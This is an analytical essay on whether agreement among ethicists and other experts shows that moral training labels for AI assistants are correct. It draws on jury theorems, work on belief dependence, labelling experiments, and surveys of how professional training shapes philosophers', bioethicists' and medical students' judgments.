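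Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They were responding to real signs of illness, and they had seen many infants become sick or recover. Experts who make long-term political forecasts fail the first condition because events are too irregular, and their forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease himself.

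Moral cases follow some patterns. Deceit and danger to others count against an action in many cases, although philosophers called particularists deny that any principle captures how such features combine.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a user takes the nine ethicists' advice and reports the colleague, and an inspector then finds a cracked pressure valve. The ethicists would learn that the danger was real, but not whether the user had a duty to report it or whether a private talk would have been a better first step. If the inspector found nothing and the colleague lost their career, the advice might still have been right, given what the user knew. Cases in a dataset are often hypothetical and have no outcome. McGrath mentions one kind of moral feedback, social unrest as evidence of injustice, but it is much slower and more ambiguous than a blood test.

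Ethicists get quick feedback from colleagues, who tell them whether a judgment seems plausible. This can teach them to judge as their profession does, but it teaches them to judge correctly only if the profession is already right.

Whether a panel meets the conditions therefore depends on what its members are supposed to be right about. Safety engineers can learn their profession's standard from disciplinary rulings and from colleagues who correct them, so their quick judgments about it may deserve trust. A person could also learn to predict public opinion by checking guesses against surveys, but there is no comparable feedback for moral truth.

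Skill in one task also doesn't guarantee skill in a related one. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. They cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by whether studies had found real expertise in them. Livestock judges and chess masters did well, while court judges, psychiatrists and clinical psychologists did badly. Nurses and physicians appeared in both groups because they were expert at some tasks and not others. A psychiatrist who is bad at predicting patients' futures may still be good at recognising a harmful reply to a suicidal user, but a developer would need evidence of skill at that specific task.

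A developer can't solve the problem by asking the panelists how sure they are. Kahneman and Klein found that people, including experts, are poor at telling their correct intuitions from their faulty ones. Confidence often depends on how well a person's information fits together, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people very sure. Nine ethicists who had read the same few whistleblowing cases might all be confident for this reason.

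These conditions apply to intuition, but ethicists can also reason slowly. How much this helps depends on the task. A rater who has 200 replies to score in a morning will mostly use intuition. A panel that spends an hour on each case can examine its reasons, but moral arguments often start from an intuitive verdict about a case, as Singer's does with the child in the pond. Some philosophers defend these intuitions by comparing themselves with other experts. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* explains the comparison: nobody doubts physicists' judgments about physics just because ordinary people's are unreliable. But physicists, unlike ethicists, can check their judgments by experiment. A later section covers experiments that test whether philosophers' intuitions are steadier than other people's.

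### Skill with arguments and skill with verdicts

Philosophers might be good at finding the relevant considerations and checking arguments without being better than others at reaching the right verdict. Mintz-Woo develops this idea by distinguishing two kinds of expert. A Strong Moral Expert knows, or at least reliably believes, the correct moral position and can work out what follows from it. A Weak Moral Expert knows several positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each, but doesn't know which one is. The weak expert produces valid arguments, whose conclusions follow from their premises, and the strong expert produces sound ones, whose premises are also true.

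Mintz-Woo claims only weak expertise for philosophers, for two reasons. A political scientist or a literary critic might hold the correct moral position just as often as a philosopher, and even if one group were right more often, nobody has a reliable way to tell which.

Weak experts could still contribute a lot to the case of the falsified record. One might point out that a rule of always reporting false records would also require the user to report a colleague who wrote down the wrong date by accident. Another might notice that the user heard about the falsification only from a rival of the colleague. They could also show that the answer depends on how likely an injury is under a theory based on consequences, but might depend on whether the user promised to uphold the safety rules under a theory based on duties. Each of these observations would improve the dataset, and other people could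 check them without trusting the ethicist's moral judgment.

A bare "yes" contains none of this. It is only a verdict, and philosophers' advantage is most in doubt for verdicts. A developer who hires nine ethicists and keeps only their votes discards the part of their work that is easiest to defend.

The two skills may not be so easy to separate, and most of the philosophers in the global survey would probably agree. People who spot bad arguments should avoid the wrong verdicts those arguments lead to, but this protects them only from errors of reasoning. If nine ethicists all start from the false premise that loyalty to colleagues never matters, they can reason flawlessly and still agree on the wrong answer.

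### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Since verdicts are hard to check, a developer might prefer to ask raters only factual questions, such as whether the record was false and whether anyone could get hurt. A fixed rule could then label the case "urge the user to report" if both answers are yes. This looks more objective because the raters never have to make a moral judgment.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method gives the same labels as asking people directly about the rule. They invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features. The pet policy, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

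For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments. Twenty crowdworkers answered factual questions about whether each of the three features was present in an item. They never saw the rule, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker marked any feature. Another 20 crowdworkers read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should have given the same results.

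The share of workers whose answers amounted to "violation" differed between the two groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. The factual questions usually produced more violations. People judging the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the other group did. Someone who would call a dog "large" in a list of factual questions might hesitate if the answer meant that the dog couldn't live in the building.

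| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average gap in the share of "violation" answers | About 10 points (clothing, comments) to 20 points (meals, pets) |
| Items on which the two groups differed significantly | 3.5% (comments) to 37.8% (meals) |
| The same, for disputed items only | Up to 63.3% (meals) |

An item was "disputed" if at least 20% of the workers who answered the factual questions disagreed with the rest. Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the features were for, such as deciding whether the clothes could be worn in an office. This group's labels still differed from those of the people who judged the rule, so missing context does not explain the gap.

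The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested how well they predicted people's direct judgments of whether the rule was violated. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from training on direct judgments with 20% to 40% of the labels corrupted, or with 50% to 95% of the data removed.

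Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation could harm someone, while a wrong description is only inaccurate. They did not test this explanation directly. Their raters were crowdworkers applying invented rules, and the researchers chose items that arguably had at least one banned feature. The gap might be smaller or larger among ethicists or engineers.

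If experts do show such a gap, agreement among them won't reveal it. One panel could agree that the safety record is "seriously misleading", which under the developer's rule means the assistant should urge a report. Another panel, asked directly whether the assistant should urge a report, could agree that it should not. Adding experts to either panel would not make the two labels match, because the difference comes from the questions asked.

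The better label again depends on the target. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgments as correct because they want models to reproduce how people apply rules. That makes sense if the target is the public's judgment. If the target is moral truth, the extra leniency could be wise caution about accusing people or reluctance to enforce a good rule.

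## When agreement is evidence that a judgment is correct

Once a developer has decided what a label should capture, agreement can be evidence that the label is right. The usual reasoning, given in *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), is that if independent annotators keep agreeing more often than chance predicts, their labels must reflect something they have in common and not just noise. *Sceptical Thoughts on Philosophical Expertise* (Licon, 2012) makes an analogy with calculators. If nineteen of twenty always give the same answers and one differs, the odd one out is probably faulty, because nineteen are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way.

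But nineteen calculators with the same defective chip would also agree. How strongly the nine ethicists' agreement supports their judgment depends on how often each is right and how likely they are to be wrong together. Probability theory shows how much each factor matters.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. It applies to a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two assumptions:

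- **Competence:** every member has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- **Independence:** whether one member is right has no bearing on the probability that another is.

If both assumptions hold, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

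Take five ethicists who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four ethicists are right. The majority is right about 84% of the time, or 90% with nine ethicists. Groups do better than their members because different members make mistakes on different questions, and the others outvote them.

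The theorem requires a right answer that does not depend on the vote, but that answer can still depend on what people think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral standard that a society constructed for itself would meet this requirement, as long as it existed before the group voted. The theorem therefore applies to any of the four targets described earlier, although an ethicist may be more accurate about some than others.

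### What nine yeses are worth

Condorcet's theorem gives the reliability of majorities in general, but the developer knows how this panel voted. To weigh the nine yeses, the developer can compare how probable they would be if "yes" were right with how probable they would be if it were wrong. This comparison is called the likelihood ratio. For nine independent ethicists who are each right 70% of the time, it is:

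0.7⁹ / 0.3⁹ ≈ 2,050

Multiplying the odds before the vote by this ratio gives the odds after it. A developer who began with even odds should now put the odds that "yes" is right at about 2,050 to 1. A single ethicist's "yes" would have given odds of only 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

Now add a 10% chance that a single shared source, such as the casebook in which every silent worker caused a disaster, fixes all nine answers. The source is also right 70% of the time. The ratio becomes:

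(0.9 × 0.7⁹ + 0.1 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.3⁹ + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 3.5

A small chance of complete dependence has removed nearly all the extra weight of the other eight ethicists.

| Chance that one source fixes all nine answers | Likelihood ratio of nine yeses | Probability that "yes" is right, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,050 | 99.95% |
| 0.1% | 128 | 99.2% |
| 1% | 16 | 94% |
| 10% | 3.5 | 78% |
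| 100% | 2.3 | 70% |

The ratio falls so far because independent judges of this quality are rarely unanimous. All nine would reach the right answer only about 4% of the time, whereas judges with a shared source would always agree. The unanimous vote is therefore a reason to suspect a shared source. If the developer starts with even odds that "yes" is correct, nine yeses raise the probability of a shared source from 10% to 73%.

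Unanimity can therefore be weaker evidence in a larger panel. With the same 10% chance of a shared source, four yeses out of four have a ratio of 7.7, but twenty out of twenty have a ratio of only 2.4. An eight-to-one vote would be far more convincing than a unanimous one. Its ratio would be about 377, because the dissenting vote rules out a source that fixed every answer. In practice, one dissenting vote is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because real influences seldom fix every answer. A casebook could make ethicists more likely to say "yes" and still leave room for a dissenter.

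### How many independent judges a panel is worth

For partial dependence, analysts can use the correlation between two judges' errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always make the same errors. Suppose n judges give graded ratings, their errors are equally large on average, and every pair has the same correlation. Averaging their ratings then removes as much error as averaging this many independent judges:

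effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3, nine judges are worth 9 / 3.4, or about 2.6, independent judges. Adding judges raises this figure towards a limit of 1 / r, so no panel with this correlation is worth more than about 3.3 independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, nine judges are worth 5 and the limit is 10. The limit exists because averaging cannot remove the error that judges share.

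The formula is exact for averages of graded ratings but only approximate for yes-or-no votes. A developer can't determine either r or the shared bias discussed earlier from an agreement score.

### Why experts' answers correlate

Correlation between experts' judgments can be a sign that they are accurate. Two independent ethicists who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions, since they will both be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. Two people tossing coins would agree on 50%, and the ethicists agree more often only because each is usually right.

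Barnett's *Belief Dependence* therefore defines independence relative to the right answer, as the strict definition earlier does. Dependence weakens the inference from agreement to correctness only if it remains after conditioning on the right answer.

Good evidence can create such dependence when all the experts share it. The nine ethicists all read the same description of the case, which makes them more accurate if the description is sound. But if the user mistook an honest correction for a falsification, the description misleads all nine. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the votes on many expert panels depend on a shared body of evidence rather than directly on the truth. Adding members makes such a panel more likely to reach the conclusion that the evidence supports, which may be wrong.

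Agreement can support a judgment even when the experts share the same evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the philosophical debate, imagine two experts who separately accept a claim after reading the same new book. Their agreement is better evidence than one expert's word, because each used their own knowledge to judge the book. One may catch a bad argument that the other would miss, but neither can catch an error that the book and their existing knowledge don't reveal.

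Shared teaching can produce agreement between experts who have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex from its strut, all using the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. If they all say that a chicken is male, the probability that they are right is still 90%, the same as if only one of them had said so, because anyone who knew the method could have predicted that they would all agree. Nine ethicists from nine universities would be in the same position if they all applied the same rule about whistleblowing without error.

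The wording of an item can also push all the experts in one direction. If the description says that the colleague "endangered the whole workforce", every ethicist reads the same alarming phrase, and having them vote in secret would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent just because the voters did not influence one another. Even a hot or noisy room can make several people's judgments worse at once.

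Discussion can make a panel's verdicts less accurate even if it makes every member more accurate. Suppose nine ethicists are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. Their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. If a meeting raises each ethicist's accuracy to 80% but leaves all nine with the same opinion on every case, the panel is right only 80% of the time.

### Experts who repeat or check one another

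Philosophers have argued about how much evidence an opinion adds when it depends on someone else's. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a non-expert should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether to side with the one more experts support. He compares some supporters to a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers would be a mistake, just as hearing a rumour from a fourth person does not make it more credible if all four accepted it from the same source.

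Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. When a second expert agrees with the first, the first expert's ratio is multiplied by:

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio stays the same. Someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, also adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

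A majority can therefore have less evidence behind it than a minority. Seven of the nine ethicists might repeat what one teacher told them, while the other two independently reach the opposite judgment. If the teacher and the two ethicists are each right 70% of the time, the evidence from the seven favours their judgment by 2.3 to 1, and the evidence from the two favours theirs by 2.3 × 2.3, or 5.4 to 1. The two are more likely to be right, but a majority vote would choose the seven's label.

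Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that dependent opinions are not worthless in general. He thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey developed a related objection in 2013, which Barnett explains with three students in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth gives another, which Chad copies. For Lackey, the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's reasoning first, two people have examined the answer. If he only made sure that Beth was good at logic, his agreement is still some evidence that she is reliable. Lackey accepts that blind copying adds nothing, but blames this on Chad's irrational way of forming beliefs, and concludes that we don't need a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

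Barnett's chicken example is a problem for that conclusion. The millions of people who study the strut are all rational and reliable, yet together they count as only one opinion. Barnett proposes that an opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had. This handles Lackey's cases too. Chad's agreement counts if he might have found a mistake and changed the answer. But if we already know that he judged Beth reliable and always copies people he considers reliable, his answer adds nothing further. The useful evidence was his opinion of Beth, which we would still have if he had missed the exam.

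The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Goldman allowed that an expert can add evidence by hearing another's reasons, looking for objections and finding that they fail, and Lackey agrees that an expert who only repeats another's view adds none. For a developer, the important question is how much more often a second expert accepts right answers than wrong ones.

On some panels, one ethicist writes a label and another checks it. If the checker approves every correct label and catches half of the wrong ones, approval multiplies the odds that a label is correct by 1 / 0.5, or 2, which is close to the 2.3 from an independent second judgment. If the checker approves 95% of labels whether or not they are right, approval leaves the odds unchanged. Approval from eight checkers who each catch half of the wrong labels would multiply the odds by 2⁸, or 256, if they missed mistakes independently,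 but only by 2 if they all missed the same ones.

Adjudication can fail in a similar way. Barnett describes someone who asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. This person may be more reliable than any one of the friends, but their answer gives no further evidence to anyone who already knows the other three. Likewise, if a senior ethicist always confirms the majority's label, the confirmation adds no evidence that the label is correct.

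### When experts are more often wrong than right

By Condorcet's theorem, if each expert is right less than half the time, a majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows. If independent ethicists are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time in a group of five, 27% in a group of nine, and about 2% in a group of 101. If all nine ethicists in a group answered "yes", the odds would be 38 to 1 that "yes" is wrong.

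A person who knew nothing could be right half the time by tossing a coin, so someone who does worse must have been misled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which lying witnesses seem honest. A judge who is right about most trials could still be wrong about most of these. Similarly, ethicists who learned from the one-sided casebook might do well when the user ought to report and badly when a private talk would be better.

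An average can hide this. Suppose 90% of cases are ordinary and each ethicist is right about 75% of them, while the other 10% are misleading and each is right about only 25%. Each ethicist is still right 70% of the time overall, as in the first calculation. But nine yeses have a likelihood ratio of about 9 instead of 2,050, assuming that misleading cases are equally common whichever answer is right. That ratio reflects the 9 to 1 odds that a case is ordinary, and a larger panel could not improve on it. A majority of nine would be right 86% of the time, and no panel would be right more than 90% of the time.

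The example also shows why Condorcet's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Within each type of case, ordinary or misleading, the ethicists' errors can be independent, but their competence on the misleading cases is below one half. Across all the cases their average competence is 70%, but their errors correlate because a misleading case tends to mislead everyone. Dietrich (2008) argues that this problem is general, because the two assumptions are never both justified under the same understanding of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore favours a weaker theorem, which requires only that members are competent more often than they are equally incompetent. Larger groups still do better under this theorem, but they remain fallible at any size.

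Competence can also depend on which answer is right. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, points out that Condorcet's theorem implicitly assumes an expert's "yes" and "no" are equally trustworthy. Suppose ethicists say no only when they notice a serious objection to reporting. If reporting is wrong, each has a 40% chance of noticing the objection. If reporting is right, each has a 5% chance of imagining one. A yes then multiplies the odds in favour of reporting by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, while a no divides them by 0.40 / 0.05, or 8. Starting from even odds, if the nine ethicists judged independently and voted seven to two for "yes", the odds would be about 2.6 to 1 that "no" was right. A developer who kept only the majority's answer would therefore choose the label that was less likely to be right.

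### Telling a correct label from a shared bias

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, designed a quality-control method that treats a correct label and a shared bias as rival explanations of agreement. It starts with an existing label and keeps a probability for each combination of whether the label is right and whether a bias is affecting the raters. After every new judgment, the method updates these probabilities and then either accepts the label, has another rater inspect it, gets a fresh label, sends the case to a stronger arbitrator, or leaves it unresolved.

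In the model, raters are more likely to support the label if it is right, and also if they are biased towards it. The invented figures below satisfy the model's equations and show how the effects of correctness and bias can be confused.

| Chance that an inspector supports the label | No shared bias | Shared bias in favour of the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label is right | 70% | 93% |
| Label is wrong | 30% | 70% |

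A correct label without bias and a wrong label with bias both get support in 70% of inspections, so more inspections cannot tell them apart. Yang and colleagues prove that if a label is wrong and the bias is this strong, a method that treats the inspections as independent keeps raising the probability that the label is right. With their own method, that probability levels off. If it starts at 50%, with a 10% chance that the bias is active, it settles at 90%.

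The method has to track the probability of each combination of label correctness and bias, not just the separate probabilities that the label is right and that there is a bias. If the two likely explanations are "right without bias" and "wrong with bias", another inspection is useless. If they are "right with bias" and "wrong without bias", another inspection is very informative, because the chance of support is 93% under the first and 30% under the second. In both situations, there could be a 50% chance that the label is right and a 50% chance that there is a bias.

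To distinguish between the explanations that inspection can't separate, a developer needs a judgment that the bias affects differently. One option is a fresh label. If fresh labels are unaffected by the bias and right 70% of the time, they will match the existing label 70% of the time when it is right and only 30% when it is wrong. But fresh labels won't help either if the bias distorts them as much, relative to their accuracy, as it distorts inspections. For the falsified record, asking a tenth reader of the same casebook whether "yes" seems correct is another inspection with the same bias. Asking someone who learned from different cases and hasn't seen the panel's answer is more likely to separate the explanations.

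Yang and colleagues tested the method on 40 factual claims, with language models as the raters. They gave the inspecting and relabelling models a shared background text that could be misleading. One claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937, its actual publication date. The background text gave the date as 22 September, and both models wrongly supported the claim. The method estimated a chance of about 76% that their answer was right, but still sent the claim to a third model for arbitration. That model looked up evidence without seeing the background text and corrected the label.

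The method made no errors on the 40 claims, while the version that treated judgments as independent made only one. A simple fixed rule (get a fresh label, then call the arbitrator if it differs from the original) also made no errors, though it cost more. The test therefore doesn't show that a developer needs such elaborate modelling to avoid mistakes.

Their analysis of LLMBar, a benchmark for models that judge other models' answers, is more direct evidence that repeated agreement can be uninformative. On its deliberately tricky items, later judgments supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. The judges were almost exactly Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, so an additional supporting vote multiplied the odds that the initial choice was right by only about 1.004.

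Yang and colleagues could calculate these rates because they had reference answers. Before the main test, they used 16 other claims with known answers to set their model's figures. A developer who wants the moral truth about whistleblowing has no such answers, so the probabilities that go into the model would be partly guesswork.

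## Whether professional training makes experts judge alike

A whole profession could have an effect similar to that of the invented casebook in which every silent worker causes a disaster, because its members read the same texts, pass the same exams and argue with one another for years. If this makes their judgments more alike, a process known as homogenization, nine of them might agree even when they are wrong. The evidence so far suggests that training makes judgments more alike on some questions but not on others, and some of the uniformity may exist before training starts.

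### Five reasons a profession might agree

Suppose most ethicists think the assistant should urge its user to report the falsified record, while the public is evenly split. The ethicists may have changed their minds during their studies. People who already favoured reporting may have been more likely to choose ethics, or students who opposed it more likely to drop out. Ethicists may also come from similar families and share political or religious views that would lead them to the same answer whatever they had studied. Or they may know something that most people don't, such as how rarely a private talk gets a false record corrected.

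A developer who uses ethicists' agreement to validate moral training data needs to know why they agree. If they agree because of a fact they have learned, their agreement is useful evidence, and the developer can check the fact. If they already agreed before they studied ethics, untrained people with the same opinions would have given the same answers. If their training produced the agreement, it is harder to interpret, because a course can teach students to judge cases better or just teach them the accepted answers.

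A field can look united just because some students dropped out. In a class of 100 ethics students, say 60 favour reporting, 40 oppose it, and none ever changes their mind. If 6 supporters and 28 opponents leave, 54 supporters and 12 opponents remain, raising support from 60% to 82%. In a large field with these proportions, the chance that nine randomly chosen members all favour reporting would rise from 1% to about 16%.

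Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Training changes judgment | Students' answers change during the course, while those of similar students in another subject don't |
| The field attracts like-minded people | New students differ from other people before the teaching starts |
| Dissenters leave | Students who later drop out give different first answers from those who stay |
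| Members share a social background | Experts give much the same answers as non-experts with that background |
| Members share knowledge | Non-experts move towards the experts' answer once they learn the same facts |

Most studies compare experts with lay people at one point in time, which can show that they differ but not why. A longitudinal study, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions over several years, can test the first three explanations if it starts when students begin their training and also follows students of another subject. Even then, the two groups may differ in other ways, because students choose what to study.

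### Philosophers and their textbook cases

Some of the clearest evidence that a profession has its own way of judging comes from a study of judgments about knowledge rather than morality. In *Expert or Esoteric?*, Starmans and Friedman (2020) compared when 204 philosophers, 1,581 academics in seven other disciplines and 336 lay people would say that someone knows something.

Some of their questions involved Gettier cases, in which a person has good reason for a belief that is true only by luck. For example, someone might glance at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Philosophers generally deny that this person knows the time. The other academics and the lay people called some Gettier beliefs knowledge. Reminding them of the possibility of error also made them much less willing to say that someone knew something, but it had no effect on philosophers.

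The other academics' answers were closer to those of the lay people than to those of the philosophers, although the academics were more sceptical about knowledge than either group. This suggests that advanced education in general does not explain the philosophers' answers. Starmans and Friedman therefore discuss the worry that philosophers have learned an unusual concept of knowledge in an echo chamber.

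Ho, in *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible*, replies that the same data show philosophers getting something right. A person can't know something false, such as that Paris is in Italy. No philosopher in the study attributed knowledge to a person with a false belief, but 52% of lay people and 29% of the other academics did, though some of them may have been using "know" loosely. If non-philosophers go wrong on such a basic point, Ho argues, we have no reason to prefer their answers about Gettier cases. But in one type of Gettier case, where the person's evidence is genuine, a growing number of philosophers now agree with lay people. Ho takes this to mean that philosophical reflection is useful but fallible, not that it is indoctrination.

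Ho's reply addresses who is right but doesn't explain how philosophers came to agree. Ho admits that philosophers have no agreed procedure for telling when reflection has succeeded, because they largely decide by consensus what counts as a good argument. As a test, Ho suggests giving philosophical training to academics from other fields, who should be critical enough to resist indoctrination, and seeing whether they come to share philosophers' judgments. But even critical students may accept a teacher's answer to a puzzle they have never thought about, so a better test would include puzzles that the course doesn't cover.

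Researchers at the University of Warsaw compared taught and untaught cases. They followed 226 undergraduates: philosophy students and a comparison group of cognitive science students. The students judged the same ten philosophical cases up to seven times, from their first semester until just after their three-year degree. The researchers combined each answer with the student's confidence in it, which gave most cases a score from −5 (a very confident no) to +5 (a very confident yes).

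The largest changes followed a first-semester course that covered two of the cases in detail. One was a Gettier case. In the other, a driver looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes, and the students had to say whether the driver knows it is a barn. The textbook answer in both cases is that the person doesn't know. The philosophy students' average score for the Gettier case fell by about 1.6 points, and on the barn case they went from leaning towards yes to leaning towards no. The comparison group's answers stayed much the same.

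The course did not cover a third case about knowledge, and the philosophy students' answers to it barely changed. If they had learned a general skill at judging such cases, their answers to this one should have changed too. The researchers concluded that the students had probably adopted their teachers' verdicts on particular cases.

Three of the ten cases came from moral philosophy, where the effects were weaker. In one, a person wakes up connected to a sick violinist who will die if disconnected. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who invented the case, argued that the person has no duty to stay connected. Midway through a two-semester ethics course, the philosophy students had moved about one point away from Thomson's view, towards saying that the person does have this duty. By the next semester they had moved back. Their answers to an untaught case, about a machine that could give them any experience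 they wanted, did not change significantly. They became surer that a killer who could not have done otherwise was still responsible, but only at the last measurement, well after the ethics course had ended.

The researchers suspect that ethics teachers encourage students to challenge the textbook answer more than epistemology teachers do. If so, a philosophy degree may make students' moral judgments converge less than their judgments about knowledge.

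The researchers also looked for selection and dropout. Philosophy students already differed from the comparison group in the first round on two of the ten cases, including the barn case, so the subject may attract people with somewhat unusual intuitions. Students who had stopped answering by the third round had first given much the same answers as those who continued. This suggests that dissenters were not especially likely to leave, although a student can stop answering questionnaires without leaving the course.

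The cognitive science students in the comparison group at Warsaw also take about 150 hours of philosophy, which could have hidden some effects of training. The study also ended soon after the first degree, so it can't rule out that a more general skill or a stronger professional outlook develops during a doctorate.

A developer could use these results by checking whether a case, or one very like it, is in the standard textbooks. Nine ethicists might agree about a famous whistleblowing case because they all learned the same answer to it. Their agreement would then be worth little more than one opinion, as with Barnett's millions of people who judge chickens by the same method. A learned answer is less likely to explain their agreement about what a chatbot should tell its user, since few of them can have been taught one as students.

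### Moral views in bioethics and medicine

Bioethicists, who study ethics in medicine and biology and often advise on policy, differ from the public on several moral questions. In *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) surveyed 824 bioethicists in the United States and found them more likely than the public to think abortion permissible and less likely to accept compensating organ donors. *Survey*, Pierson's online summary, reports that 87% considered abortion permissible and 15% thought it permissible to pay for organs such as kidneys.

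The bioethicists were far from unanimous on other questions. Only 59% thought clinicians may help patients end their lives. Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, reports that this is fairly close to the views of physicians and the public. If a developer drew nine bioethicists at random from a field with these proportions, there would be about a 29% chance that all nine accepted abortion, but less than a 1% chance that all nine accepted assisted dying.

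The respondents were alike in several ways. Kusterbeck reports that 81% were white, 87% described themselves as at least slightly liberal, and only 4.5% were conservative. Most had a parent with a degree beyond college. Pierson told Kusterbeck that bioethicists may have reached different conclusions from the public because they had spent their careers reading and thinking about the issues, or because the field may attract people who already hold these views. Researchers can't tell from a single survey which explanation is right. This survey may also misrepresent the field somewhat, because 52% of the people the researchers contacted did not complete it.

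Religious and non-religious bioethicists differ on abortion and assisted dying, which is some evidence that background matters and that professional training does not strongly homogenize moral judgment. *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala, 2024) reports on 200 scholars who write for or edit bioethics journals. Among theists, 60.5% rejected the claim that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of atheists. On voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75% and 3.7%. Pierson and colleagues also found that the more religious bioethicists were, the less likely they were to accept abortion and assisted dying.

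Based on the figures from Räsänen and colleagues, a random panel of nine atheist experts in bioethics would include no opponent of abortion about 39% of the time. For nine theist experts in bioethics, the chance would be about 1 in 4,300. A developer who reported only the panelists' profession would therefore leave out much of the reason for their agreement.

*How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation* concedes that bioethicists are unrepresentative of the public, but calls them "far from homogeneous" because they come from different disciplines and increasingly use non-Western ideas. This is a fair reply to the worry that they all reason in the same way, but a philosopher, a lawyer and a nurse can still have the same politics. The field has so few conservatives that a developer who chose a panel by discipline alone would probably end up with none.

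Medicine provides some evidence that training itself can change a moral view. In *New Zealand medical students’ views of euthanasia/assisted dying across different year levels* (2021), Nie, Smith-Han and colleagues asked students whether the law should let doctors provide or administer a lethal medicine to patients who request it. Among second-year students, 65% said yes, close to the 68% support that earlier research estimated for the public. Among fifth-year students, only 39% did, close to the 41% that another study found among general practitioners. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for gender, ethnicity and religion.

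They think medical education is the most likely cause. But they questioned different students in each year instead of following the same students over time, and only 28% of those contacted replied. They cite similar differences between earlier and later years at medical schools in Germany, Hong Kong and Puerto Rico, and a weak difference in the opposite direction at one in England.

Shared knowledge could explain part of the change. Some of the older students who opposed the law argued that good palliative care can make dying peaceful, which was not a main theme among younger opponents. Researchers could test this explanation by giving members of the public the same information about palliative care and measuring whether their support for the law falls.

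If training did cause the change, it moved the students' average view closer to that of doctors but made the students agree with each other less often. In the second year, 65% said yes, 14% said no and 21% were unsure, so two students picked at random would have given the same answer about 48% of the time. In the fifth year, 39% said yes, 34% said no and 27% were unsure, which lowered the chance of a match to about 34%. The students may have learned reasons to doubt a popular view without finding another they could agree on.

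### Clinicians who share training and still disagree

Three psychiatrists with similar professional training disagreed widely when they rated chatbot replies about mental health, even though they used the same rubric and attended a 90-minute calibration session. Jafari and colleagues had them score 360 replies from four language models on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, which is poor on any of the usual scales. Even averaging all three ratings gave a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56.

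Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a reply explained the limits of what an AI can do. Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Alpha would be negative if, for example, one psychiatrist always gave a 4 and another always gave a 2, because they would differ by two points every time, whereas scores paired at random would sometimes match.

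One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, while Expert A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Because C gave nearly all the replies the same score, the negative alpha doesn't mean that C disliked the ones A liked best. The gap between their scores would matter little to a developer ranking the replies, but it would be decisive for one who wanted to know whether they were acceptable.

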